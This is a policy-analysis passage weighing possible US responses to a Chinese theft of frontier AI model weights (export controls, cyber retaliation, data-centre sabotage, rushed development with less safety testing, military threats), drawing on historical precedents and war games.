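Tighter controls would be the easiest response. Washington would need only moderate confidence that China was responsible and a willingness to risk its trade relations. Few legislators would object, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill against model theft unanimously (CNAS, 2026). Controls are meant to avoid a confrontation, but they can add to the rival's fear of falling behind permanently. In the board game, interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made relations less stable.

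Retaliation in cyberspace would require more of the United States, which would have to be sure enough of the culprit to punish it, have access to something the culprit valued, and accept that using the access would probably reveal it. US Cyber Command did something similar on a small scale around the 2018 midterm elections, when it cut off the internet connection of a Russian company that spread propaganda on social media. Nothing in the experiments or the war games suggests that a similar operation against a Chinese hacking unit would start a war.

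Sabotaging the thief's data centres would be harder to justify, because it would rarely solve the problem. Copies of the stolen weights fit on ordinary hard drives, so the victim couldn't be confident of destroying them all. The victim could destroy or disable chips, but an intelligence unit might need only 80 of them to run a model like Mistral Large 4, and could keep them anywhere. Sabotage makes sense only if the thief is using thousands of chips to train a successor, in places the victim can find and reach.

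The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009. Iran replaced them, kept enriching and didn't respond with open military force. China might react differently, since Stuxnet was covert and Iran had no nuclear weapons. In the scenario *AI 2027*, after China steals an American model, US cyberattacks do little damage because China has cut its data centres off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

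Faster development with less testing is the most likely of the dangerous steps, because nobody has to identify the thief. A company only has to believe that somebody has its model and can build on it, and to have tests or safeguards that it is free to drop. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes an extreme version, in which both governments know that an advanced system is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will build it first. The board game gives this some support, since its technology companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. A rule requiring every American developer to run the same tests would limit their freedom to skip testing, although a frightened government could suspend the rule.

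A threat of military force would require several unlikely things at once. American leaders would have to be nearly certain who had the model, believe that it would soon give China a decisive advantage, and think that a strike could prevent this without unacceptable consequences. States have bombed their enemies' advanced technology before. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike China today, neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963, but President Johnson and his advisers decided against it in September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test.

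Beliefs about AI could change this calculation even if the military balance stayed the same. According to the newsletter Import AI, a RAND study of preventive attacks found that AI makes war more likely if people believe in very powerful AI. If Mazarr is right, that belief is currently much more common in American laboratories than among Chinese officials, but the country behind in the race would have the most reason to act on it.

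A theft would be most dangerous during an unrelated crisis. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. An intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to alter them or shut the servers down, and the defenders would have trouble telling what the intruder intended. In calmer times they would investigate first. But if Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan and the American armed forces relied on the model, officials might mistake the theft for sabotage and respond before investigating. The new US-Chinese incident channel could carry a warning or a denial, but the Americans would still have to decide whether to believe it.
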